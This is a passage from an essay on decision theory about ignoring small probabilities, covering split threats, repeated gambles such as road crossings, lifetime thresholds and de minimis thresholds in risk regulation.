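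Another chapter of the book, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), explains why some limits hold better than others. "No gas" is simple, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. If a country allows itself one nuclear target, it will find a second and a third almost as compelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* also warns against defining a transgression by a critical amount. When the cumulative effect of many steps is what matters, Schelling thinks it may be more credible to threaten a small penalty for each. To deter a man from kicking a dog, for example, one would threaten a modest punishment for every step he takes towards it.

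If the firm applies the threshold to each request separately, its decision rule requires it to comply every time, even if it has set the obvious limit of handing over no files. The firm loses 1 by refusing a request, while complying adds only a risk that it ignores. A limit of 500 files would be no easier to keep, because the 501st file adds no more risk than the first.

The firm would have a reason to refuse if it feared that one file would lead to more. If handing over the first file has about a 1 in 970 chance of leading it to hand over the other 999, the total risk from the first request is above the threshold. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar argument about seat belts, that someone who talks himself out of wearing one today can use the same logic on later trips, so he should stop himself now. The argument works only for an agent that distrusts itself. A firm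 that is confident it can stop after one file has no reason to refuse, and it may be just as confident tomorrow.

A penalty agreed in advance is more dependable. Before the first request, the firm could sign a contract to forfeit 100 for every file it discloses. If it expects 1,000 requests and foresees that it would grant them all, it faces a 4.9 per cent chance of ruin, and by its own standards should be willing to pay nearly 48,000 for such a contract. Once it has signed, disclosing a file costs the firm 100 for certain, so a nuisance worth 1 is no longer enough to make it comply. A threshold agent can therefore keep refusing if it considers the whole series of requests in advance and makes it expensive to give in later.

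The firm could also keep a running total of the changes in probability it has ignored. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes this for series of trades like the devil's, with the agent counting the total in full once it reaches the threshold. The firm would then give away two files and refuse the third, because it would now count a risk of about 0.00015, or an expected loss of 150. The rival's best reply is to make the next request look unrelated to the earlier ones, much as Schelling's trespasser claims that he crossed the border by accident.

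### One threat worded as a thousand

A threatener can also split the harm instead of the demand, without making harm any less likely overall. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger will carry out his threat, which is ten times Buffon's threshold, and that the harm is 1,000,000. The agent would pay up to 1,000 to have the threat withdrawn. The stranger then says he will choose the punishment by drawing one of a thousand cards, each naming a different one, such as burning down the barn, poisoning the well or stealing the horses. The agent considers all the punishments equally bad, and each has a probability of 1 in a million. A naive discounter that lists them separately will ignore every one and refuse to pay even 10.

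The danger is the same as before. The stranger will draw only one card, so the probabilities add up to 1 in 1,000. The new wording hurts the agent, which now runs a risk it would have paid to avoid. It also hurts a stranger who wants money, because he has given up his leverage. Only someone who wanted the agent harmed would word the threat this way. The stranger would do better to combine separate dangers. If the agent ignores ten different threats of 1 in 20,000, no two of which can both happen, he can present them as a single 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster.

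Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. Pascal would face it even without a stranger if he described the future down to the minute. He would then discard every outcome, including those in which nothing goes wrong. That would leave no probability to rescale, so he could not use naive discounting to decide what to do.

The agent can solve the problem these cards pose by merging outcomes between which it is indifferent, a cure that Kosonen calls Individuation by Preference. The thousand punishments then become one outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agent pays. Kosonen contrasts this with the philosopher John Broome's principle that outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's principle would help an agent with whims, such as a slight preference for disasters that happen on a Tuesday.

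Neither principle helps if the punishments really differ in severity. Suppose the agent loses 1,000,000 if the first card is drawn, 1,000,001 if the second is drawn, and so on up to 1,000,999. These are a thousand different outcomes, because it is rational to prefer a smaller loss. Each has a probability of 1 in a million, so the agent ignores them all. The agent would have given up 1,000 to avoid the original threat, but it will give up nothing now that the stranger has made 999 of the punishments slightly worse.

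The firm's plan for dealing with its rival has the same weakness. The firm treated ruin as a single outcome when it worked out what the contract was worth. But it would presumably prefer to be ruined a day later, so ruin on the tenth day and ruin on the eleventh are different outcomes, and the probability of ruin on any given day is at most 1 in 20,000. The firm could consider all 1,000 files together, as a single prospect, and still ignore every way they might ruin it.

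Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which a whole number from −1 to, say, 10,000 is picked at random and the player wins that many dollars. Each of the 10,002 possible results is slightly less probable than Buffon's threshold. The average prize is $4,999.50, and the most the player can lose is one dollar. The game is obviously worth playing, but every result is a different amount of money, so a naive discounter ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate.

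Kosonen considers the reply that an agent in this position could lower its threshold until some outcomes count. This would help the player of Pruss's lottery. It doesn't work when every outcome has a probability of zero, as when a perfectly sharp dart lands on a board where each point is worth a different amount, though one might say that such cases hardly arise in practice. The reply also doesn't help against the stranger with the cards, because the outcome in which he does nothing has a probability of 99.9 per cent. That outcome already counts, so the agent has no reason to lower the threshold.

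Pruss considers a more charitable reading of the rule, on which the agent discards improbable outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Against the cards, this works fairly well. The agent can discard 100 of the punishments, which together have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other 900 still give it a reason to pay up to about 900. Pruss complains that the rule doesn't specify which outcomes to discard. In his own lottery this hardly matters. With a million possible prizes, discarding the lowest hundred or the highest hundred changes an average of about $500,000 by only $50. But it matters a great deal if one of the cards threatens something on the scale of Pascal's mugging. An agent that discards the worst punishments first can ignore that card, while one that starts with the mildest is again at the stranger's mercy. (Pruss's own answer is to trim both ends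 of the distribution.)

Another possibility is to merge outcomes that are nearly equal. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* explains why the agent can't merge improbable outcomes of any size. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a prospect gives ten million units with a probability of 1 in 1.5 million and one unit with the same probability. Merged, they become an average of about five million units with a probability above the threshold, so the enormous prize counts after all. A mugger could exploit this by adding a trivial threat to his enormous one. The essay therefore merges outcomes only if they lie within some tolerance of each other, such as a factor of ten. This deals with losses between 1,000,000 and 1,000,999, but the stranger can respond by making each punishment a hundred times worse than the last. The essay concedes that its method fails in a case of this kind, with two million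 equally likely payoffs that lie far apart, but replies that no theory evaluates such a prospect sensibly.

That may be true of the prospect's exact value, but the agent doesn't need an exact value to see that it is in danger. If the mildest punishment costs 1,000,000, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing at least that much, however far apart the others are. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends a theory that sometimes permits an agent to ignore very improbable outcomes, remarks that its limit applies to sets of outcomes instead of single ones and so avoids the problem of individuation. (The limit also varies with the other stakes, so it does not supply a general threshold.)

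If the firm asks how likely it is to be ruined by the thousandth day, the answer is 4.9 per cent, whether or not it cares which day the ruin happens. Pascal can ask the same kind of question when he faces a single mugger and still keep his wallet, because his chance of losing 10^18 happy days or more is only 1 in 10 quadrillion.

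## Repeated small gambles and the proposal to judge similar choices together

The firm finds a 4.9 per cent risk of ruin only because it considers a thousand days instead of one. Many ordinary habits have the same structure. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) roughly estimates the danger of crossing a road without looking both ways. He assumes 2,000 injuries a year in the United Kingdom, a population of 70 million and one crossing per person per day, which gives a risk of about 8 in 100 million for an average crossing. Assuming that not looking makes a crossing 100 times as dangerous, the chance of a serious injury is about 8 in a million per careless crossing.

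Buffon's threshold is nearly 13 times higher than that. A pedestrian who compares each crossing with the threshold separately will therefore never look. But the combined risk of 13 careless crossings exceeds it, and one a day for 70 years gives about an 18 per cent chance of at least one serious injury, if the risks are independent. A pedestrian who always looks has a lifetime risk of about 0.2 per cent. The factor of 100 is a guess, but even a factor of 10 would give the careless pedestrian a lifetime risk of about 2 per cent.

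Lewis is mainly answering people who dismiss a risk of one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand, as another case of Pascal's mugging. He first suggests that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more on those grounds, because pilots, engineers and insurers routinely guard against such risks. The road leads him to qualify this. We can slice up a risk so that every piece looks negligible, he notes, and yet endorse the precaution as a whole. So he would count a risk if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". (A careless crossing passes this test on its own, but someone could slice it further, lane by lane.)

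### Isaacs's objection and the reply of Smith and Monton

Nicholas Smith defended ignoring small probabilities in a 2014 paper. According to Kosonen, he reasoned that decision theory already ignores outcomes with probability zero, and that because decision-making is a practical activity, nobody can be required to do it with infinite precision. Standard theory assigns no definite value to the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game, and Smith wanted to find one. He did not propose one probability threshold for every situation, and he held that the threshold might not apply at all to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.

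That last qualification matters here because a road crossing, as described above, has two possible outcomes, and so does a refusal to pay a mugger. If the threshold doesn't apply to either, then under Smith's theory a pedestrian should look both ways, but Pascal has no special reason to refuse the mugger. Anyone who wants protection from muggers must apply the threshold to simple gambles as well. *An offer you can't refuse* recommends Smith's theory as a protection of this general kind, arguing that a malicious person can exploit expected-utility maximisers by offering gambles that their theory overvalues, but can't exploit agents who follow Smith in this way. Repeated small gambles are a different method of exploitation, and they work best on an agent with a threshold.

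In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem for discounting that, on Kosonen's account, arises when an agent makes choices over time. To illustrate a problem of this sort, suppose the pedestrian saves five seconds whenever he doesn't look.

1. On the first crossing, the chance of injury is below the threshold, so he may ignore it. Not looking is better by five seconds.
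2. If he gets across safely, the second crossing has the same risk and saves the same time. If it was rational not to look before, it is rational not to look now.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later crossing, so he may ignore the risk on all 25,550 of them.
4. Together, the careless crossings save him about 35 hours and give him an 18 per cent chance of serious injury.
5. He can't ignore a chance of 18 per cent, and if he had to accept or refuse all the crossings at once, he would refuse.

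Smith (in a 2016 response to Isaacs) and Monton (in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*) reply that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together. On this view, the mistake is in step 2. The second crossing looks just like the first, but the pedestrian should not have judged the first on its own. He should compare the 18 per cent with his threshold, and then look every time.

There are reasons to judge similar choices together besides saving the threshold. Kosonen quotes a similar remark by Derek Parfit, who thought we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not "when the chance will be taken a very large number of times". The proposal also fits the reasons Smith and Monton give for ignoring small probabilities. A carpenter can ignore half a millimetre when cutting one board, but not when laying a hundred boards end to end, so Smith's argument from limited precision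 already implies a finer tolerance for a long series. Monton objects to maximising expected utility because "you only live once" and the maximiser doesn't take seriously enough how that one life actually goes. This concern extends to repeated gambles, since a life that contains 25,550 careless crossings may go very badly.

But once an agent judges choices together, adding one more choice can greatly change their combined value. Kosonen imagines many couples who each choose between a guaranteed mediocre life for their child and a tiny chance of an excellent one. If k couples take the chance, the probability that any child gets an excellent life is still negligible, but with k + 1 couples it reaches the threshold and counts in full. For the pedestrian, k is 12. If a serious injury is a loss of 1,000,000, he values the risk of 12 careless crossings at zero and the risk of 13 at about 102. Kosonen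 accepts that the value of a series of choices is therefore not simply the sum of their separate values.

A critic of thresholds might welcome the collective reply as support for maximising expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This supports maximising to the extent that the whole series should guide each choice, and Smith and Monton have accepted a premise much like that. The pedestrian who pools all his crossings behaves just as a maximiser would. The argument is harder to apply to muggings, because even a very long series of them will almost certainly yield nothing.

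### Which choices belong together

This reply depends on which choices count as similar. If the pedestrian groups his crossings by street, and never crosses the same street more than 12 times, he can ignore the risk on every street and still get run over. If he groups together all the dangers he will ever face, the total risk is far above any threshold, and it becomes unclear what he may still ignore. A mugger whose threat has a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion could then argue that it belongs in the same group as everyday dangers like stairs and gas cookers, and that Pascal should count it in full.

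Grouping by the kind of harm is not much better. A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, imagines that an unhealthy diet adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers each disease separately will ignore them all, but if the risks are independent, the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63 per cent. The reader finds it very strange that a scheme of categories should decide what we eat. Another reader suggests grouping gambles that have the same probability, but notes that this isn't quite right either. A person might expect less than one serious car crash and less than one dangerous fire in a lifetime, but more than one such event in total. It would make no sense to judge the two risks separately just because one is slightly more probable.

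A more promising idea is to group the choices that a single policy can settle. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends a single policy for seat belts, based on the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, which it puts at about 1 in 100. The pedestrian can likewise decide once and for all to look both ways. He has no comparable reason to decide about crossings and muggers together, since looking both ways does nothing about muggers.

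Policies can be as artificial as categories, though. "Look both ways except on Elm Street" is a policy, and so is the same rule with any other street as the exception. Lewis's amendment helps because it counts a risk if any reasonable way of grouping choices makes it large enough. The pedestrian can't dismiss the risk by dividing the crossings more finely, because a lifetime of crossings is still a reasonable group. The amendment leaves "reasonable" undefined, but the definition matters less for the mugger, because someone would have to group 10 billion threats like his to reach even one in a million, and nobody faces that many.

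Even if the agent has found the right group of choices, it still needs a way to tell which of the many improbable outcomes in the combined gamble it may ignore, as with the firm's thousand files. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure for doing this either leads the agent to accept tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs again or makes its preferences circular. Judging choices together therefore answers the objection about repetition only if the agent already has a good way to apply the threshold to a complicated gamble.

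### Risks already survived and the last choice

After 69 years of careless crossings, the pedestrian has about 365 left. He is unhurt, and the crossings he has survived can't injure him now. Whether he should still count them makes a difference to what he does:

| Crossings he counts | When he fails to look | Total risk he ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Only the present one | Always | About 18 per cent |
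| The present one and those to come | On the last 12 crossings | About 9 in 100,000 |
| The present one and earlier careless ones | On the first 12 crossings | About 9 in 100,000 |
| Every crossing in his life | Never | None |

Counting only future choices seems natural, since a decision can't affect the past. But it means that an old man may stop looking about a fortnight before his last crossing, which sounds foolish but adds very little to his risk. If he counts the whole series, he has to look even on the final crossing, although a visitor who will cross only once, with the same risk, need not. Kosonen asks whether an agent should refrain from discounting the last choice of a series even if it would discount the same choice on its own. The agent could do this by sticking to an earlier plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, but she argues that combining resolute choice with discounting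 has untenable results.

Ross (1999) recounts an older puzzle, in which a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson turned down one favourable bet but was willing to take 100 of them. Samuelson proved that somebody who would reject the bet at every level of wealth should also reject any series of such bets. Such a person would rather not take the last bet, whatever they have won or lost by then, so they should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

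The same argument applies to the pedestrian, with the opposite result. Whatever happened on earlier crossings, he would rather not look on the last one. So looking on all but the last is better than looking on all of them, looking on all but the last two is better still, and so on until he never looks. Someone who accepts the collective reply must stop the argument at the thirteenth crossing from the end. By then the combined risk of the crossings he plans to make without looking exceeds the threshold, so he can't ignore the risk of one more. This is at least consistent, as long as he accepts Kosonen's point that the choices in a series don't have separate values that add up. Ross complains that Samuelson's correct but limited result led people to think it is always a fallacy to accept a series of good bets after refusing one. Treating one gamble differently from a hundred does not by itself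 show that someone is irrational.

In reality the pedestrian doesn't know which crossing will be his last. Suppose there is a 1 in 20,000 chance after each crossing that he will never make another. If he never looks, his total risk of being injured is about 14 per cent, and it is still about 14 per cent a decade later, because his prospects haven't changed. So he never reaches a point where he knows that few crossings remain and can stop looking.

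A small chance of a long series of gambles can also be enough to require caution. Suppose a visitor expects to cross the road only once but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will settle in the country for 70 years. If he would be careless throughout, his total risk is about 1.9 in 10,000, which is above Buffon's threshold, so he should look before crossing. If he thought the chance of settling was only 1 in 20,000, he could ignore both that possibility and the risk from the single crossing. An agent that doesn't know how many gambles to expect must therefore apply its threshold to the probability of facing a long series as well as to the probability of harm.

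### A threshold that depends on the length of a life

Sotala proposes using the agent's lifetime to set how small a probability must be before the agent may ignore it. He starts from the long-run argument for maximising expected utility, which works only if the agent takes enough gambles of the same kind. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a probability of 10^-21 that he can and will. Someone who accepted one such offer every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion, and the probability that none would be fulfilled is 0.999999999998. Sotala concludes that expected utility is a poor guide here because the agent can't repeat the deal often enough.

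So he defines a probability small enough to ignore as any p for which

(number of deals with probability p in a lifetime) × p < 1.

The agent ignores an outcome that it expects to happen less than once in its life. Because the number one seems arbitrary, Sotala replaces it with R, the expected number of occurrences below which the agent ignores an outcome. He then defines expected lifetime utility, ELU(S, L, R), as the utility the agent can expect if it can make L deals in its life and accepts only those with a probability of at least S. The definition assumes that a deal with probability P pays off about P × L times.

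In his example, the agent lives for 1,000 units of time, R is 1, and the agent has three actions it can repeat. One of them has an expected utility of 10 to the power of Graham's number, a number far too large to write out.

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes in a lifetime | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
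| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | 10^(Graham's number) | about 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent ignores B and always chooses C. There is still about a 13 per cent chance that all 200 attempts at C will fail, but two expected successes are enough to pass the test.

Sotala doubts that R can be as high as 1, because people would then stop wearing seat belts. The driver with 50,000 trips to make expects to need her belt only 0.05 times. The careless pedestrian expects 0.2 serious injuries, so he wouldn't look before crossing. Lewis cites a rate of about one jet engine failure per 400,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 20,000 hours could skip the training for it. Sotala admits he doesn't know how to set R less arbitrarily. One reader complains that any value below 1 just defines Pascal's mugging away.

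Another reader says he could make a lot of money from people who follow the rule by running an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 ticket holders. One person, picked at random, pays $20,000, and everyone else receives $1. The organiser makes $10,001 each time. Someone who plays every day for 20 years expects to be picked about 0.73 times, so with an R of 1 he ignores the penalty. He earns about $7,300 but has a 52 per cent chance of paying $20,000 at least once.

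The cut-off is also very sharp. One reader objected in the comments that an agent who lives for 80 years would ignore an almost infinitely bad event that happens every 80.01 years, but would devote its whole life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. A second reader considered counting the event fully if the agent expects it at least once in its life, not at all below 0.01 times, and partly in between. He gave this up because even a small fraction of a bad enough event outweighs everything else, so the jump only moves to about once in 8,000 years. A third reader replied that nobody lives for exactly 80 years, so concern should fade as the agent becomes less likely to live long enough to see the event. This doesn't help much if concern has to reach zero somewhere, because an enormous harm will dominate the agent's choices until that point.

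Another reader thinks R has a correct value, which is the threshold that gives the best median outcome. On this view, heeding small everyday risks leaves people better off over a life, whereas a policy of paying muggers never will. The proposal is attractive but less cautious than it sounds. The careless pedestrian has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding serious injury, so in the median life he is unhurt and has saved 35 hours. Being careful gives him a better median outcome only if he adds enough other dangers to make a serious injury more likely than not.

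If R is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1, Sotala's formula amounts to Buffon's threshold applied to the total risk of a lifetime. His original argument then loses much of its appeal, because an agent with so low an R has to consider some outcomes it doesn't expect to see. His idea that a lifetime is the right period to consider remains, but he isn't sure about that either, and wonders whether L should cover a whole species. He accepts the surprising implication that someone in a dangerous place who may soon be killed has fewer deals to come and can therefore ignore higher probabilities.

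### Dividing an allowance among expected threats

An agent can use the same method for threats that arrive one at a time. It sets a total risk t that it is willing to ignore over its lifetime, and estimates the number n of threats it will receive. If the threats are independent and equally probable, it can ignore each one whose probability is below

1 − (1 − t)^(1/n), or approximately t/n.

With an allowance of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 expected threats, the cut-off for each threat is about 1 in 10 million. The threats the agent previously refused, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, are now 500 times above the cut-off, so the agent can no longer ignore them. If each threatens a harm of 1,000,000 and demands 10, the agent pays 10,000 in total to avoid an average loss of 50,000. The simpler cut-off of t/n is also safe when the threats are not independent, though it may be stricter than necessary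 if they all depend on one improbable fact.

Pascal can still refuse his mugger if his allowance for total risk is 1 in 10,000. Even if he were mugged every second for 60 years, and each mugging carried a 1 in 10 quadrillion risk, the total would be only about 2 in 10 million. But Monton's threshold is so low that six such muggings in a lifetime would exceed it, and his own reply to Isaacs implies that Pascal should judge them together. If Pascal then counts the risks in full, each mugger regains his leverage. Anyone who defends the collective reply therefore has a reason to prefer a higher threshold, even though that means ignoring some ordinary dangers.

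The agent also has to decide what happens to the allowance when it refuses a threat and survives. If it divides the full allowance afresh among the threats still to come, the cut-off rises from 1 in 10 million for the first of 1,000 threats to 1 in 10,000 for the last. A rival who knows this can keep each attempt just below the current cut-off. The agent will ignore them all, and the total risk will be about

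t × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7.5 × t.

This flaw is modest, and the agent can fix it by subtracting each risk it has already run from the allowance. That gives it a practical reason to count risks it has survived, even though they can no longer harm it.

A threatener who wants money benefits if the agent expects many more threats. Suppose a stranger demands 10, threatens a harm of 100,000,000, and has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out the threat. The expected loss from refusing is 100, but the agent ignores the risk if it expects no other threats. If it expects at least 101 such threats, all independent, the chance that at least one will be carried out exceeds the threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the agent pays every time. The stranger therefore only has to persuade the agent that other threats are coming, and partial belief is enough. If he says that there will be one threat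 a day for a year, the agent will pay the first once it thinks there is a 28 per cent chance that he is right.

He can't do this just by promising to come back himself, for the same reason instalments failed. Refusing may also deter some of the others. If the agent expects only 50 of them to persist, the total risk from refusing is 1 in 20,000, so it can keep refusing. The trick therefore works best for someone who can make threats using almost no resources, or who can show that the next threatener will come regardless.

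Dividing the allowance equally among the threats makes the stranger's task easier than it needs to be. Suppose the agent expects ten serious threats, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000. The cut-off is 1 in 100,000, so it ignores them. The stranger then arranges for the agent to receive 990 absurd letters, each with a one in a billion chance of leading to harm. There are now 1,000 threats, so the cut-off falls to 1 in 10 million and the agent pays all ten serious threateners, although the letters have raised the total risk by only 2 per cent. An agent that adds up the probabilities instead finds a total of about 5 in 100,000, which is within its allowance of 1 in 10,000, so it ignores all of them.

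A rival who wants the harm itself would prefer the agent to expect no further threats. He can describe each attempt as the last, so that the agent compares that attempt alone with the total risk it is willing to ignore. If each attempt has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, an agent that looks only ahead may believe him each time and ignore every attempt. An agent that subtracts the risks it has already run from that total will ignore the first two attempts and take precautions against the third.

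## Small hazards in risk regulation: one threshold for each hazard or one for the total

Regulators also have to decide which small risks to ignore, although nobody is threatening them. A food additive or a factory chimney may slightly raise people's risk of cancer, and no agency can investigate every such risk in full. Many agencies therefore follow a de minimis principle, which allows them to ignore a small enough risk, or at least to treat it much more lightly. The philosopher Martin Smith notes that risk managers borrowed the term from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

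Experts disagree about what has to be small for a risk to be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that the philosopher Martin Peterson looks only at the probability of harm, whereas the risk analyst Fiksel multiplies the probability by the severity. Fiksel's version would not let Pascal ignore his mugger, whose threat carries a large expected loss however improbable it is. But on either version, many risks that are each small enough to ignore can add up to a serious one.

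### One in a million

The usual benchmark for carcinogens is an added lifetime risk of one in a million. *Why De Minimis?* (2007), by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, describes how American agencies used it at the time. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider tighter limits on an industry's emissions of a carcinogenic pollutant if the pollutant raised the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk by more than one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration applied the same figure to some carcinogenic food additives, measuring the risk to a person at the 90th percentile of consumption.

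Such tests usually apply to the risk that a single hazard adds. In Adler's example, Jim has a 1 per cent chance of cancer if he avoids a toxin and a 1.01 per cent chance if he doesn't. The regulator compares the difference, 1 in 10,000, with the threshold and ignores Jim's existing risk. Suppose Jim eats 100 additives, each adding slightly less than one in a million to his risk. Each additive passes the test, but together they add about 1 in 10,000. A thousand of them would add about 1 in 1,000. According to Adler, the federal workplace safety agency would decline to regulate a carcinogen only if its risk was substantially below 1 in 1,000.

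The period matters as much as the number of hazards. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals amounts to a 1 in 2 million chance per year that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby. Over 70 years that comes to about 35 in a million, although the annual figure is below one in a million. Thresholds for flood defences are much higher. The Army Corps of Engineers designed many levees to withstand the "100-year flood", which has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. If the years are independent, a family that lives behind such a levee for 70 years has about an even chance of seeing a larger flood.

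Peterson sees no good reason to ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million, and concludes that the limit must be vague. Others have proposed ignoring risks that scientists could never detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount an argument against this by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In his example, three substances each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point, which means five extra deaths among 1,000 exposed people, but the risk starts at a different level in each case. If it was almost zero, investigators can identify all five victims. If it was 1 per cent, they will find about 15 deaths and can tell that the substance caused about five of them, but not which five. If it was 10 per cent, they will find about 105 deaths and be unable to distinguish the extra five from ordinary variation. A regulator who ignored undetectable risks would therefore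 be most willing to accept a new risk where people were already in the most danger.

### Adding the exposures together

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, discuss an example of Martin Smith's in which the total matters even with only two hazards. The threshold is 1 in 15,000. A house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing one type of asbestos and a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing another, but can't contain both. An owner who considers each type separately may ignore it. An owner who simply asks whether the house contains asbestos gets an answer of 1 in 10,000, which is too high to ignore. (Smith takes this as a reason to measure risks by how abnormal they are instead of how probable.)

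Cumulative risk assessment deals with such cases by combining exposures before anyone decides whether the risk is small. As early as 1986, a discussion published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, contrasted thresholds for each hazardous agent with thresholds for an aggregate of agents. It noted that there are many ways to aggregate, such as combining everything a single facility discharges, or only what people take in through one route, such as air, drinking water or food.

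Whether a threshold applies to each hazard or to the total can change the outcome. Suppose a factory releases three carcinogens into the air and three into a river that supplies drinking water, and each adds 0.3 in a million to the same neighbour's lifetime cancer risk.

| What the regulator adds together | Neighbour's added risk | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One pollutant | 0.3 in a million | Below |
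| The three pollutants in the air | 0.9 in a million | Below |
| Everything from the factory | 1.8 in a million | Above |
| Everything from five such factories | 9 in a million | Above |

The neighbour faces the total risk, regardless of how the agency groups the hazards. That is a good reason to use the last row, but an agency that regulates only air pollution may have no power over the river and may not know what is in it.

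An agency can also allow for accumulation without calculating a total by setting a very strict limit for each hazard. The National Academies' discussion gives the FDA as an example. If people can tolerate a total risk of 1 in 10,000 from additives, a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for each additive allows 100 of them. This is the same as dividing an allowance among expected threats, and it fails in the same way if many more arrive than expected.

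A total should also include the risks that people take on when they avoid the original one. The National Academies warn that cautious estimates that seem to protect health when each risk is considered alone may fail to do so if people end up more exposed to known dangers. For instance, an agency that bans a preservative because of a doubtful cancer risk may cause more food poisoning.

### A death that every village can ignore

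Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no de minimis threshold belongs in a theory of how people should choose. They first show that a sensible threshold must depend on the context, including how many people are exposed. If the world had 10^20 inhabitants, a lifetime fatal risk of 1 in a trillion each would kill about 100 million of them, though Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a risk of that size is negligible. By contrast, a group of 100 people might reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, since there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them will die.

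The regulator then has to choose the context. Suppose a new chemical gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, and regulators may ignore a risk of this size if it falls on no more than 100 people. A country of ten million consists of 100,000 villages with 100 inhabitants each. In any one village, the chance of a death is just under 1 in 10,000, so every village council may ignore the risk and approve the chemical. Across the country, the chemical will kill ten people on average, and the chance that it kills at least one is 99.995 per cent. By Buffon's threshold, a national regulator would have to ignore the possibility that everybody survives.

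Lundgren and Stefánsson think this is enough to rule out local decisions. The principle is meant to let people disregard risks that almost certainly won't make a difference, and a certain death does make a difference. They distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine does enough good, and a government might similarly decide that a very useful chemical is worth ten deaths. But the government has to count those deaths when it decides, and the village councils never count them.

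Adler rejects the view that regulation should protect individuals, none of whom can reasonably complain about a one-in-a-million risk. He imagines a polluting process that causes ten more deaths a year than a cleaner one, exposes some people to a risk of 1 in 10,000, and saves $70 million a year. If each death counts as a loss of $6 million, the savings exceed the losses by only a sixth, which would not satisfy anyone who believes that people have a right not to be put at risk. If the risks and the savings are both 100 times smaller, nobody's risk exceeds one in a million, but the savings still exceed the losses by only a sixth, so the process is no easier to justify.

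Adler's smaller process is also exactly one hundredth of the larger one. If a firm replaced its plant with 100 small ones that affected the same people, each could pass a one-in-a-million test while the total remained at ten deaths a year. The firm could do this without threatening or deceiving the regulator.

The alternative is to apply the threshold to the whole population over time. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that this is too demanding for ordinary decision-makers. To judge one new chemical, a regulator would have to consider everyone it might affect, now and in the long run, along with any other chemicals people will introduce later. They doubt that even an ideally rational regulator could do this, because the future may not be fully determined. The principle would also no longer save effort, which was one of the main reasons for having it. And if regulators may choose freely between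 the local and the national view, a village council could treat a chemical's risk as negligible when the ministry finds it unacceptable.

A related problem arises for the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm without waiting for scientific certainty. Stefánsson notes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that it may require a regulator to forbid a set of chemicals but allow each chemical in it, even if they do not interact. A threshold for total risk can have the same result. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and each chemical adds an independent risk of one in a million, a regulator can allow any 100 chemicals but not 101.

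This is consistent as long as "allow each" means allowing it on its own, just as a host may offer a guest any one cake on the plate but not all of them. The difficulty comes when the regulator must decide on the chemicals one by one. A regulator who forgets earlier approvals will allow all 101. One who remembers them but can't see ahead may use up the allowance on food colourings and then have to refuse a valuable preservative. Stefánsson concludes that a risk manager can't safely apply the precautionary principle without foreseeing every future decision and recalling every past one. He adds that many other decision rules have similar trouble when trivial harms add up.

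### The playground paint

Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose options A and B have the same costs and benefits, except that B carries a risk below the threshold. They set out the possible results as follows, using numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

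If state 3 is improbable enough, someone who ignores it will consider A and B equally good. This violates statewise dominance, because A is better than B in state 3 and never worse. Naive discounting has the same defect in the case of the stranger who asks Pascal only for a nod.

To show that the case is realistic, they describe a committee choosing paint for a playground. A risk analyst has to rank the paints only by their health effects. One paint contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and another does not. State 3 is the possibility that a child with the condition comes to play there. If that is improbable enough, the analyst must report that the two paints are equally safe. They plainly aren't, and if they cost the same, the committee could avoid the danger at no extra cost.

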